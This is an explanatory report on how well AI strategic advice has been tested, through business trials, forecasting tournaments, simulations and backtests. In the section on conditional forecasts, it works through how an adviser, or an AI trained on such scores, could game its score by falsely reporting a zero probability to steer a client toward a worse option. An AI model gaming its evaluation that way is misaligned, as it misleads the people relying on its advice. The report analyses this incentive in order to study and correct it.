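Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, returned nine years after the experiment and found that the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. Managers often blamed staff turnover and directors' lack of time. A large gap still remained between treated and control plants. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread between firms. Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of business support, reports a 26.7% gain in productivity, measured in looms per employee, and says treated firms were more likely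 to be using consultants seven years after the programme ended. The long-run difference between the groups may therefore include the work of later consultants, whom the treated firms hired partly because of the trial.

The second trial covered smaller firms and more varied advice. Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar (2018), in *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises*, studied 432 firms in Mexico. According to an earlier working paper on the trial, a lottery gave 150 firms in Puebla subsidised consulting. Each met consultants from one of nine local consulting firms for four hours a week over a year.

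Productivity and return on assets both rose. The article's abstract also reports an increase of about 50% in the number of employees and the total wage bill, still present five years after the programme. The researchers took these figures from Mexican social security records, so they didn't have to rely on owners answering a survey years later.

The practices that improved differed greatly from firm to firm. J-PAL's *Boosting Firms' Productivity in Mexico with Consulting Services* suggests that the consulting may have worked through several channels, including better marketing and accounting. A firm can learn a lot from this trial about whether to hire a consultant, but much less about whether to follow a consultant's advice to open a second shop.

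### A GPT-4 adviser for Kenyan entrepreneurs

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial that comes closest to measuring how AI strategic advice affects earnings. The trial took place in Kenya in 2023 with 640 small business owners recruited through Facebook advertisements. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Most made between $15 and $340 a month in profit from businesses such as fast-food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés.

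About half of the owners received free, unlimited use of a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp. Its instructions described the situation of small Kenyan businesses, so that it would suggest borrowing from family or joining a savings group instead of raising venture capital. It answered each question with three to five practical suggestions, and the owner could type a number to read more about one of them. A restaurant owner used it to think through a menu change, and others asked about hatching chickens or coping with bankruptcy.

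The control group received business-training guides from the International Labour Organization as a placebo. Earlier research had found that such guides almost never change anything, and only one of the 640 owners mentioned them when describing changes to the business. Without a placebo, owners with the assistant might have reported better figures just because they knew somebody was trying to help them.

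Otis and colleagues surveyed the owners three times before the trial and four times in the two months after it began. They combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index, measured in standard deviations. Before the results came in, they registered a plan to compare owners who started above the median on this index with those who started below it.

| Owners | Effect on the index | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
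|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 | none detected |
| Below the median at the start | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 8% worse |
| Above the median at the start | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 | 15% better |

The figures above are from the 2024 version. The version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* published in the journal *Management Science* reports a loss of nearly 10% among the weaker owners and a possible gain of over 15% among the stronger ones. The gain is uncertain because the interval for the stronger owners includes zero. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is clearer. In the 2024 version, the difference was 0.27 standard deviations, and the probability of a gap that large by chance was about 1%.

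Given the width of the interval, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an average effect only if that effect was at least about 0.16 standard deviations, which would mean a change of more than 10% in revenue or profit. The trial would probably have missed the effect of an assistant that raised every owner's profit by 5%.

### Which advice the owners carried out

Otis and colleagues searched the full text of the conversations for the source of the gap. The stronger and weaker owners sent similar numbers of messages on similar topics. The researchers also trained a model to predict from an owner's questions whether the owner was in the stronger or weaker half. It was right 49.2% of the time, which is worse than always guessing the larger group. It did no better with the assistant's answers.

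The average owner received nearly 24 suggestions and could carry out only a few. Among weaker owners, 39% of the control group mentioned discounts or advertising among the changes they had made, and the rate was 11.8 percentage points higher for those with the assistant. Stronger owners described more specific changes, such as finding another source of power during blackouts, renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or stocking a new car-wash detergent. They were also far more likely to credit the assistant without being asked.

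Otis and colleagues think the stronger owners could tell which suggestions suited their business, while the weaker ones fell back on generic advice that lost them money. David Holtz, a co-author, told Columbia Business School that people "need expertise as a complement to AI access". This is plausible, but the lottery doesn't support it as it does the figures in the table, because the owners who received the assistant chose which suggestions to follow. Owners who choose discounts may differ from the others in cash, location or competition, and any of these could explain why they did badly. Otis and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory and say they don't know whether helping the weaker owners choose better would remove the harm.

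The short follow-up may also explain part of the 10% loss. Discounts and advertising cost money at once but may bring in customers later, so some of this spending might not have paid off within two months. The gains among the stronger owners could also have faded after that. The researchers acknowledge that they can't see effects beyond this period.

The result also contradicts earlier experiments, in which AI helped the weakest workers most. Those experiments mostly gave people one well-defined task, such as writing a press release or answering a customer, whereas a business owner first has to decide which tasks matter. The operators in this report also have to decide that, so the Kenyan result is more relevant to them, even though running a street-food stall is very different from running a ministry.

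GPT-4 is now several generations old, and Otis and colleagues gave it only a short set of instructions. A newer model might ask more questions before recommending a discount, or make fewer poor suggestions, and either could reduce the harm to weaker owners. We can't estimate by how much from a trial that ended in November 2023.

### Trials with newer models, and what they measure

A later trial of 515 high-growth startups, *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), had larger effects than the Kenyan study, which Koning also co-wrote. The treatment group found 44% more uses for AI, was 18% more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the control group. Its demand for outside investment fell by 39.5%.

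*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that all the startups in the trial received technical training and credits for using advanced AI models. A randomly chosen group also received case studies of how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, while the control group attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. The trial is evidence that good examples help young firms use AI over a ten-week programme, but it did not test advice from an AI system.

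Revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so the average can be a poor guide to how a typical firm did. Suppose that in a control group of 100 startups, 95 earn 10,000 each and five earn 200,000 each, so the average is 19,500. In the treatment group, 95 also earn 10,000 each, but the top five earn 550,000 each. The average is now 37,000, or 1.9 times as high, although 95 of the 100 startups gained nothing.

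Researchers have registered more direct tests of AI advisers. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a trial in Kampala that gives half of a group of entrepreneurs a customised language model to help them understand their customers, then tracks business practices and performance over several surveys. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (Cirera, 2026) lists sales, profits and employment among the main outcomes, with a final survey in 2027. That trial combines digital tools with messages about business registration and about how a firm compares with others in its industry, so if sales rise, the researchers may find it hard to tell which part was responsible.

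Profit takes time to measure, so some trials measure an earlier outcome instead. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (Globerson, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by Google and a non-profit that teaches entrepreneurship. School students at summer camps practised business tasks with simulated teammates run on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A teammate might propose a flawed product to test whether the student noticed. Control students did the same tasks on a worksheet and could use ordinary AI tools.

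At the end of the camp, teachers and volunteer judges scored the students' business plans. The 36 students who had been offered the simulated teammates averaged 67.6%, compared with 60.5% for the 16 control students (p = 0.047). The sample is small and the result is only just statistically significant. The scores reflect how much experienced people liked the plans, none of which had to earn money.

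Globerson and colleagues also found that students who completed more practice tasks scored higher. Ten students in the treatment group completed none and averaged 59.3%, while the five who completed five or six averaged 79.7%. But the number of tasks each student completed wasn't randomised. Keen students probably practise more and write better plans, so some of that 20-point difference is likely selection bias.

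A Bocconi University study of acquisitions shows how hard it is to get beyond such scores. According to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials in advance, at least 400 experienced managers from medical technology and biotechnology each spend about an hour judging one real acquisition. After a short training video, some use only web search, some also use ChatGPT with GPT-5.4, and others use Aristotle, a system of AI agents that the university built to reason about strategy. The managers say whether they would buy, how likely the deal is to succeed and what they would pay.

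In the first version of the entry, from October 2025, the main outcomes were ratings of each manager's written reasoning and the manager's own estimate of success. The researchers changed this in April 2026 and now plan to compare the managers' probabilities with what happens to the acquired business, using seven objectives that its board had set for the three years after the deal closed in November 2025. They can't observe that outcome before the last quarter of 2028.

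The change makes the study a better test of advice, but all 400 managers are judging the same deal. The researchers will use the Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so a lower score is better. Suppose managers with ChatGPT put the chance of success at 70% and those with web search put it at 60%. The ChatGPT group will score better if the deal succeeds (0.09 against 0.16) and worse if it fails (0.49 against 0.36). Which group scores better therefore depends on how one acquisition turns out, and recruiting 4,000 managers wouldn't change that. Using seven objectives helps a little, but the same management and market will affect all of them. And because the deal went ahead, nobody will see how the buyer would have done without it.

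### Why online shops can test so much

Online retailers are in a far better position because they can randomly assign customers to groups as often as they like. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied seven experiments that a large cross-border shopping platform ran between September 2023 and June 2024. The platform added generative AI to one part of its business at a time, such as search, product descriptions or the chat that answers questions before a purchase. The samples ranged from tens of thousands to tens of millions of users or products.

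The chatbot that answered questions before a purchase had the biggest effect, raising sales by 16.3%, partly because customers in the control group had no live help at that stage. Better search and product descriptions raised sales by about 2–3%, and the changes to advertising had no detectable effect. Product returns and customer ratings got no worse, so there was no sign that the extra sales were purchases customers regretted. Managers had picked the parts of the business they thought most promising, so the results probably overstate what AI would do for an average part.

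A 2% effect on spending is hard to detect because spending varies so much between visitors. If most visitors buy nothing and a few buy a lot, the standard deviation of spending per visitor might be ten times the average. Detecting a 2% rise then takes 15.7 × (10/0.02)² ≈ 3.9 million visitors in each group. Very few organisations have that many, and those that do can run such trials only on decisions they can make separately for each visitor.

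The platform can use a randomised trial to find out which chatbot sells more, but not whether it should have been a cross-border platform. Fang and colleagues describe their estimates as short-run and note that some of the gains may disappear if rivals adopt the same tools.

### Grading an adviser or grading its advice

Otis and colleagues randomised access to an adviser in Kenya, so their trial was not designed to measure whether following a particular recommendation helps. Suppose 100 owners get an adviser, and half carry out a suggestion that raises their profit by 10 while the other half carry out one that lowers it by 10. The average effect of access is zero, the same as if no suggestion had any effect. To measure the effect of each suggestion, the researchers would have to randomise the suggestions themselves, for example by showing each one to some owners and hiding it from others.

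Testing each suggestion in its own trial is impractical for open-ended advice. In the Kenyan study, the assistant produced 4,207 different suggestions, and the most common one, to engage with the local community, appeared only 59 times. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, larger than the one among the stronger owners, takes 15.7 × (1/0.2)² ≈ 392 owners in each group. Testing every suggestion would take millions of owners, and the results would not show whether the next suggestion works.

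Trials with large companies also have too few cases. If every company in the FTSE 100 agreed to a lottery, with 50 receiving an AI adviser and 50 not, the trial would reliably detect only effects of at least √(15.7/50) ≈ 0.56 standard deviations. If annual growth has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the adviser would have to add 5.6 points to it. Many of these companies are also rivals, which would distort the comparison as it did for the six grocery chains. Few boards would let a lottery decide whether they used an adviser, and no group of countries is likely to draw lots for a pension reform.

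Governments have an advantage over companies in running trials, because many of their policies apply to thousands of people individually. The labour ministry can test the recommendation to prefer vocational training without grading its AI system. It can assign jobseekers by lottery to either training or job-search help and compare the two groups. This measures Y(1) − Y(0) for the choice the ministry faces, although the later benefits of training could take years to appear. The grocery chain could run a similar trial on a smaller scale by randomly assigning some towns to home delivery and others to price cuts.

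### From Tennessee to the whole of California

Even a well-run trial of the policy itself can mislead a government that then adopts the policy everywhere. Class size is a well-known example. In Tennessee's Project STAR, which began in 1985, researchers randomly assigned pupils and teachers in the first years of school to small classes of 13 to 17 pupils or regular classes of 22 to 25. Pupils in the small classes did better in reading and mathematics.

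In 1996 California began paying schools to cut classes in the same early years from around 30 pupils to no more than 20. Both the old and new classes were larger than those in Tennessee, so the trial had not tested the change California was making. The bigger difference was in the number of extra teachers needed. Cutting classes from 30 pupils to 20 takes 50% more teachers, which for 1.8 million pupils means 30,000 more. The schools in the Tennessee trial could easily find the few they needed, but Californian schools were all looking at once, and many hired people without experience or a full teaching certificate.

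The economists Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin estimated the effects of smaller classes and of the new teachers separately in *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement* (2009). Smaller classes raised scores in reading and mathematics, but the influx of inexperienced and uncertified teachers cancelled part of the gain, especially in schools with many poor pupils. Tennessee's result was sound for Tennessee, but multiplying it by the number of pupils in California would have overestimated the gain there.

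California also made its policy hard to evaluate, because nearly every district took the money within a few years. Few schools with large classes remained for comparison, so Jepsen and Rivkin had to rely on year-to-year changes in class size.

The labour ministry could make the same mistake. A lottery among 500 jobseekers might show that training as an electrician raises earnings, because the town has vacancies for electricians. Training 50,000 people could fill every vacancy and push down pay, and the ministry might run short of good instructors. It could detect some of this by randomly choosing towns in which to train far more people. But then it would be comparing a few dozen towns instead of thousands of people, and luck would again make all but the largest effects hard to detect.

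## Testing the adviser: forecasts, simulations and past cases

A lottery can test a policy that applies to thousands of people, but a board usually faces its choice only once. It can still test the adviser, much as patients who can't know how their own operation will go ask how the surgeon's earlier patients fared. An operator could give an AI system tasks that resemble strategic decisions but have checkable answers. If the system does well, the operator has a reason to take its other advice more seriously.

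A test score stands in for the quality of an adviser's strategic advice, much as an early indicator stands in for an outcome. It is useful only if advisers who score higher also give better strategic advice. Suppose an AI system gets 80% of the test tasks right. If half of the operator's real decisions resemble the test, and the system is right half the time on the rest, its hit rate on real decisions is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%. If only one decision in ten resembles the test, the hit rate is 53%. The test doesn't measure how many real decisions resemble it, so the operator has to guess.

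### Thirty projects on Kickstarter

On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the public pledges money for products that don't exist yet. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked AI models and people to predict which of 30 Kickstarter technology projects would raise the most. All the projects launched after every model's training data ended, so no model could have read how they turned out. The researchers collected the predictions over three days from 31 October 2025, while the projects were still raising money, and put them in a public archive before the results came in.

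Everyone worked from the same summaries of about 500 words, which GPT-5 had written from the campaign pages. The summaries left out the product's name, the name Kickstarter and the money raised so far. Each of 19 models compared all 30 projects in pairs, in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons per model. For each comparison, the model wrote a short analysis and then had to pick a winner. The researchers ranked the projects by their number of wins.

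The researchers recruited 346 managers online. Each manager made three comparisons, together they covered the same 870, and the researchers pooled their choices into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper, while being filmed and without using any technology.

The table compares the best model with the people. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order matches the real one, and 0 means they are unrelated. The last column shows the money raised by a forecaster's five favourites divided by the money raised by the actual top five.

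| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |

The models' lead over the managers is clear, since a gap that large would arise by chance about once in a thousand times. The lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the best of 19 models on 30 projects, so its score was probably helped by some luck. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the exercise with the models alone on 26 new projects, the correlations were somewhat lower. The models' ranking was moderately similar to that in the first round, with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro again among the best.

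The last column is less informative than it seems. The two most successful projects, a control ring for heavy keyboard users and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised about $482,000 and $429,000, together 78% of the money raised by the top five. Anyone who put both among their five favourites was sure of a high score, so the managers could get 85% with a ranking that was barely better than random.

When Csaszar and colleagues merged the best investor's ranking with Gemini's, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.67. They call this an "augmentation trap" and warn that a person with the final say over a more accurate model can make its predictions worse. They limit the warning to tasks like this one, where everyone has the same standardised information and the model is already much more accurate.

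For an operator, the most important difference between the tournament and a strategic decision is that Kickstarter publishes the result of every project. A forecaster who prefers the vacuum cleaner still finds out how much the keyboard ring raised, and that preference doesn't affect how much either project raises. The grocery chain will see the result of only one option, and its profits from home delivery will depend partly on how well it runs the vans. Csaszar and colleagues make a similar point about acquisitions, where the result depends on both the market and how well the buyer integrates the business.

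The campaigns also ended within weeks, and raising money is only the start of a business. The tournament is good evidence that some models can tell which products will attract buyers, but it doesn't test whether they can predict how an action would change the outcome.

### Giving the forecaster a chatbot

The models in the tournament made the predictions themselves, but operators more often read what an AI system has written and then decide. Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim (2026), in *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, tested this with 348 people who had experience of making business strategy decisions. Participants watched two pitch videos from 2023 Kickstarter campaigns, listed the pros and cons of each product and chose the one they thought would do better. One product, a water-filter bottle, raised the money it sought, reached customers on time and went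 on sale outside Kickstarter. The other, a charging and storage device for power sockets, did none of these.

The researchers randomly gave some participants a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and set time limits for some. The chatbot had transcripts of the videos and instructions to list weighted pros and cons. Without a time limit, people who used it considered an average of 9.4 kinds of factor across the two products, compared with 4.1 for people who didn't, but they made fewer points about each kind (1.6 instead of 2.4).

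With no time limit, 66% of people chose correctly with the chatbot and 62% without it. Under time pressure, the figures were 65% and 54%. Neither difference was statistically significant. People with the chatbot reported more information overload and felt less ownership of the analysis.

The experiment could easily have missed a real benefit, since each of the four groups had only 71 to 105 people. Reliably detecting a rise from 62% to 66% would take about 2,250 people in each group. Everyone judged the same bottle and charger, so the result also depends on what the chatbot happened to emphasise about those two products. GPT-4o is an older model, and its instructions limited it to what was in the videos. Still, the breadth of considerations people listed more than doubled, while their choices hardly improved. This is a useful caution for a board, which can easily mistake a longer list of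 considerations for better judgement.

### The record of AI forecasters

Forecasting tournaments cover many more kinds of event than tests based on Kickstarter. The organisers ask questions with a deadline and a clear rule for settling them, such as whether a country will pass a certain law by December. Entrants give probabilities, and the organisers score them once the answers are known. No model can have memorised the answers, and a year of questions gives a much larger sample than a firm's own decisions.

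AI systems have improved quickly in these tournaments. In February, Metaculus (2026), which collects forecasts from the public and professionals, reported that the professionals were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, a continuously updated set of questions, found that AI systems had caught up with superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

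Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a newsletter article by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, explains that parity in these results means the difference between the two groups was too small to distinguish from chance. It also compares the tournaments to exhibition matches, since they aren't strict head-to-head contests. Most of the leading systems come from start-ups that add research tools to ordinary language models. Models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based on conversations with experts at the Forecasting Research Institute.

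Some people cite betting profits as further evidence. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on future events. But the developer drew attention because of the profit, and we don't know how many people with similar tools lost money. FutureSearch, another start-up, gained 6% from June to September on a portfolio that began at $100,000. That result is less striking, but it is also less likely to be a lucky exception.

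Companies and governments already pay for such forecasts. The start-up Mantic gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its industry and has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. AI systems have shown they can do something close to this kind of forecasting, but a regulatory forecast doesn't tell the company which strategy to choose.

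### Does the accuracy last for years?

Forecasts are less accurate for events further in the future. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't about as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but the grocery chain needs to know its profit in year five.

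There is little evidence about forecasts over longer periods because researchers have to wait for the outcomes. Astral Codex Ten mentions a single encouraging study of forecasts over 25 years, and notes that it covers only human forecasters. Today's AI systems are too new for anyone to have scored a five-year forecast from one.

An AI system can make such a forecast. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040, given a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections. After five minutes of research, the system put the chance at 7% and gave sensible reasons, such as the failure of 50 years of work on vaccines against the many viruses that cause colds. We will have to wait 14 years to learn the answer, and perhaps longer, because the United States doesn't routinely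 count colds, as the system pointed out.

A good record in one field may also not carry over to another. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem by the end of the year, which the blog counts among their failures. The Millennium Problems are a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics. Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened and adjust a little for current conditions, which works badly when the past is a poor guide.

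Some of the experts behind the post don't think this shows a weakness in the method. Even a good forecaster who gives a 95% probability should be wrong about 5% of the time, and because developments in AI are related, several wrong forecasts may amount to one mistake. With only a few years of data, it is hard to tell whether the method is at fault. The question matters for strategic advice because organisations often want such advice when something is changing.

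### Forecasts that depend on the choice

An operator choosing between options with forecasts needs a *conditional forecast* for each one, a prediction of what will happen if the operator chooses that option. The grocery chain might ask for the probability that its profit in year five will exceed 55 million if it builds home delivery, and the probability that it will do so if the chain cuts prices. It could then choose the option with the higher probability.

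But only one of these forecasts will ever be scored. Suppose adviser A puts the probability at 60% with delivery and 45% with price cuts, while adviser B says 60% with delivery and 75% with price cuts. The chain builds its delivery service and earns 60 million. Both advisers get a Brier score of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, although A favoured delivery and B opposed it. Their forecasts differed only for price cuts, which the chain never made. A prediction market has the same problem, and refunds the bets on whichever condition doesn't come true.

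Scoring only the forecast for the chosen option can reward bad advice. Suppose an adviser knows that profit has a 50% chance of exceeding 55 million with delivery and a 5% chance with price cuts. If the adviser reports both chances accurately, the chain chooses delivery, and the adviser's expected score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, where lower is better. If the adviser instead puts the chance with delivery at zero, the chain cuts prices, and the adviser's accurate 5% forecast for price cuts has an expected score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The adviser gets a better score by steering the chain to the option that is easier to forecast but less likely to succeed. A developer that trained an AI system on such scores would reward the same distortion.

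An operator with many decisions could remove this incentive by leaving some of them to chance. Suppose a ministry uses a lottery that gives the option with the better forecast a 90% chance and the other a 10% chance. It then counts the score of the chosen option's forecast ten times if that option had a 10% chance, and 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 times if it had a 90% chance. On average, each forecast has the same weight as if the ministry had always tried both options, so the adviser gains nothing by steering the choice. However, the ministry must sometimes choose the option it believes is worse, and a few heavily weighted results make the adviser's total score very noisy. A grocery chain that makes one such decision every two years could hardly use this method.

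### Accurate forecasts that point the wrong way

Even honest and accurate conditional forecasts can favour the worse option, because a decision can be evidence of other conditions that affect the outcome. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a question asked in 2025: if the Democrats win the 2026 elections, will the American economy be worse in 2027? A forecaster could correctly answer that it probably will be, because a bad economy under a Republican president would make a Democratic victory more likely and might continue into 2027. A voter can't learn from that answer whether electing Democrats would harm the economy.

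The same can happen to the grocery chain. Suppose its finances next year are equally likely to be healthy or weak, and it will build the delivery service with a probability of 80% if they are healthy and 20% if they are weak. Delivery lowers the chance of a good profit in year five by 10 percentage points either way:

| Finances | Chance of a good profit with delivery | Chance without delivery |
|---|---|---|
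| Healthy | 60% | 70% |
| Weak | 20% | 30% |

If the chain builds the service, there is an 80% chance that its finances are healthy, so the correct conditional forecast is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52%. If it doesn't, that chance is 20%, and the correct forecast is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 30 = 38%. Delivery therefore seems to add 14 points, although it actually takes away 10. An evaluator who checked these forecasts against many similar chains would find them accurate.

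A decision market, in which traders bet on the results of each option, would have the same problem. Traders would set prices near 52% and 38%, because those are the probabilities that their bets will pay off.

AI forecasters may offer a way round this. The table gives the right answer when we compare the options separately for healthy and weak finances, so the chain could ask for a forecast for each option under each combination of conditions. Ten yes-or-no variables would require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 forecasts per option, far too many to ask of a person, but an AI system would need only some extra computing. According to Astral Codex Ten, at least one company already tries something like this, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. Like other matching methods, it can fail if the chain leaves out a variable that affects both its decision and its profit.

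It is also unclear how well AI systems answer conditional questions of any kind. About a year before the post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully grasp what a conditional question was. The institute's experts expected gradual improvement. They thought AI systems were still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions, and wouldn't guess how the systems compared with an average smart person.

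### A company that can start again

Researchers can observe the result of every option in a simulation. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, to test AI forecasters. A researcher can load a saved game, change exactly one decision and play on, and so observe both Y(1) and Y(0). Repeating this many times shows the range of possible results, which lets the researcher measure how much worse AI systems are at predicting the effect of a decision than at predicting events.

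Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, used Back Bay Battery, a business school teaching simulation in which the player runs a battery manufacturer for eight simulated years. At the start, an established technology brings in about 80% of revenue and a new one, the supercapacitor, brings in the rest. Every year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a small research budget between the two technologies.

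The established business faces foreign price competition from around the fourth year, and good management can only limit the damage. The new technology earns little until several years of steady investment push it past a threshold, after which sales can grow rapidly. Players who ignore it end up with a shrinking company, and those who spend too much on it too early run out of money. In the harder version, players lose their jobs if they miss their sales forecasts badly or make losses three years in a row.

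Allen and McDonald connected 34 language models to the simulation, 21 of them proprietary and 13 open-source. They compared the models' results with the first attempts of 249 MBA students between 2018 and 2025. The composite score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and the new technology's revenue in the final year.

OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all of which beat the students' average. Early models such as GPT-3.5 did much worse. But GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did better on most other tests, also scored below the students. They made high profits from the old technology and neglected the new one. In one explanation of its decisions, GPT-5 proposed stopping all research on the new technology because it would take too long and didn't suit what customers currently wanted.

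Allen and McDonald describe this as a decline in the most recent models, but the release dates don't fully fit that description. The study used versions of o3 and o4-mini with the same date, 16 April 2025, yet o4-mini came second and o3 fell below the students. The gap may be due as much to the difference between large models and smaller ones as to time. The last runs, in December 2025, included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, and Allen and McDonald report that the late-2025 frontier models also did worse than the students. Models released since then may perform differently.

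### Whose idea of a good result?

The original instructions didn't state an aim, so Allen and McDonald checked whether the newer models had misunderstood it. When told to focus on the new technology, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better, but still worse than the lighter models had done with the original instructions. Models such as o3-mini did much worse, because they spent too heavily on the new technology and were fired early in the game. In an easier version that never fires the player, the newer models again made good profits but little revenue from the new technology, so neither the instructions nor the firing rule fully explains their weakness.

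The size of the weakness depends on how the score weights its three measures, though. Suppose one model gets 0.9 for profit, 0.3 for revenue and 0.1 for the new technology, while another gets 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. With equal weights, the second wins by 0.53 to 0.43. If profit counts for 60% and the others for 20% each, the first wins by 0.62 to 0.52. Two of the three measures reward growth and largely overlap, with a correlation of 0.76 across the models' runs, so the composite gives growth twice the weight of profit. This makes sense because revenue from the new technology in year eight indicates what the company will be worth afterwards. But an owner who needed cash within eight years might prefer GPT-5's results.

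The score also depends on which runs are in the data. Each measure goes from 0 for the worst run to 1 for the best, so one run with extraordinarily high sales of the new technology would squeeze the other scores together on that measure and make it count for less in the composite. Allen and McDonald warn against comparing composite scores across datasets and advise readers to look at the three underlying measures.

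A deeper limit is that the designers decided what would happen to the battery industry. They built the simulation to teach the "innovator's dilemma", the idea that successful companies fail because they protect their existing business for too long, so they programmed early and steady investment in the new technology to pay off. Suppose such an investment costs 30 and brings in 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If it always succeeds, it makes a profit of 70. If new technologies succeed one time in five, it loses 10 on average (0.2 × 100 − 30 = −10), and the models that refused to invest would be right.

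The comparison with students has similar problems. The students were taking a course that covered disruptive technologies, which probably prepared them to expect one, and they played unsupervised at home. Allen and McDonald treat the students' scores as context, not as a controlled comparison.

The simulation tests things that a forecasting tournament doesn't, such as whether a model can stick to a plan for years while the results look poor. Its results are better evidence of a model's habits than of its general ability. For example, an operator who learns that a model tends to favour existing business over new ventures can watch for this in its advice and ask separately for the best case for the new venture.

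### When the model knows how the story ends

Evaluators can also test an AI system on past decisions whose outcomes are known. In a *backtest*, an evaluator describes an old case as it stood before the decision, asks the system for advice or a forecast, and compares the answer with what happened. Investors have long tested trading rules this way on old share prices. Backtesting strategic advice would avoid the wait for outcomes, so an evaluator could test a system in an afternoon on a hundred decisions that each took ten years to show results.

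The difficulty, known as leakage, is that a language model may have read how the case ended. Let m be the share of cases whose outcome the model remembers, and p its hit rate on the others. Its hit rate in the backtest is

m + (1 − m)p.

A model that remembers the outcomes of half the past cases and guesses the rest with even odds scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%, but it would score 50% on new decisions.

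*Masking* tries to remove leakage by changing the names. Allen and McDonald needed it because Back Bay Battery is a well-known teaching exercise, and players and teachers have written about how to win it. They renamed the company EnergyCo, replaced the names of the technologies, customers and performance measures, and rewrote the introduction. Then they asked six models to explain each version and how to win it, from its name alone. Under the real name, four gave detailed descriptions that matched public teaching materials. Under the name EnergyCo, none gave useful advice: four invented a simulation and two said they didn't know it.

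That test shows that the new name alone didn't bring back the old solution, but not whether a model would recognise the exercise while playing it, when it can see two technologies, three groups of customers and a threatened core business. Allen and McDonald argue that any remaining leakage would affect all the models' scores without changing the comparison between them much. But some models may recognise the case more easily than others. Still, leakage is unlikely to explain their main finding, since a model that remembered the winning strategy would have invested in the new technology.

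Masking real cases is harder. If an evaluator asks whether a company that rents out films by post should move into streaming, changing its name won't hide that it is Netflix. The evaluator could remove more detail until no model recognised the case, but a strategic recommendation depends on such details, so the results would be less relevant to advice for real companies. Accounts of old cases can also reveal the outcome. After a merger fails, people writing its history will probably mention the early quarrels between the two management teams, whereas they might leave the same quarrels out of the history of a success. Csaszar and colleagues avoided this problem by saving the Kickstarter pages before anyone knew the results.

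Developers can also control what the system reads. Hindustan Times describes how forecasting start-ups give their systems snapshots of data from before a past event, then run the same question again with different instructions to see which would have worked best. This is an easy way to improve a forecasting system, but a snapshot limits only the documents the system can look up. If the event happened before the underlying model's training data ended, the answer may already be in that data. To address this, Kanis and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o had any information about the start-ups in their study and excluded those for which it did.

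A more thorough fix is to use a model whose training data ended before the event. This is easy for events a few months old, but a fair backtest of five-year strategic outcomes needs a model whose knowledge ends at least five years ago, and models that old are much weaker than the ones operators now use. Early models' poor scores in the Back Bay Battery exercise suggest how misleading their record would be as a guide to today's models.

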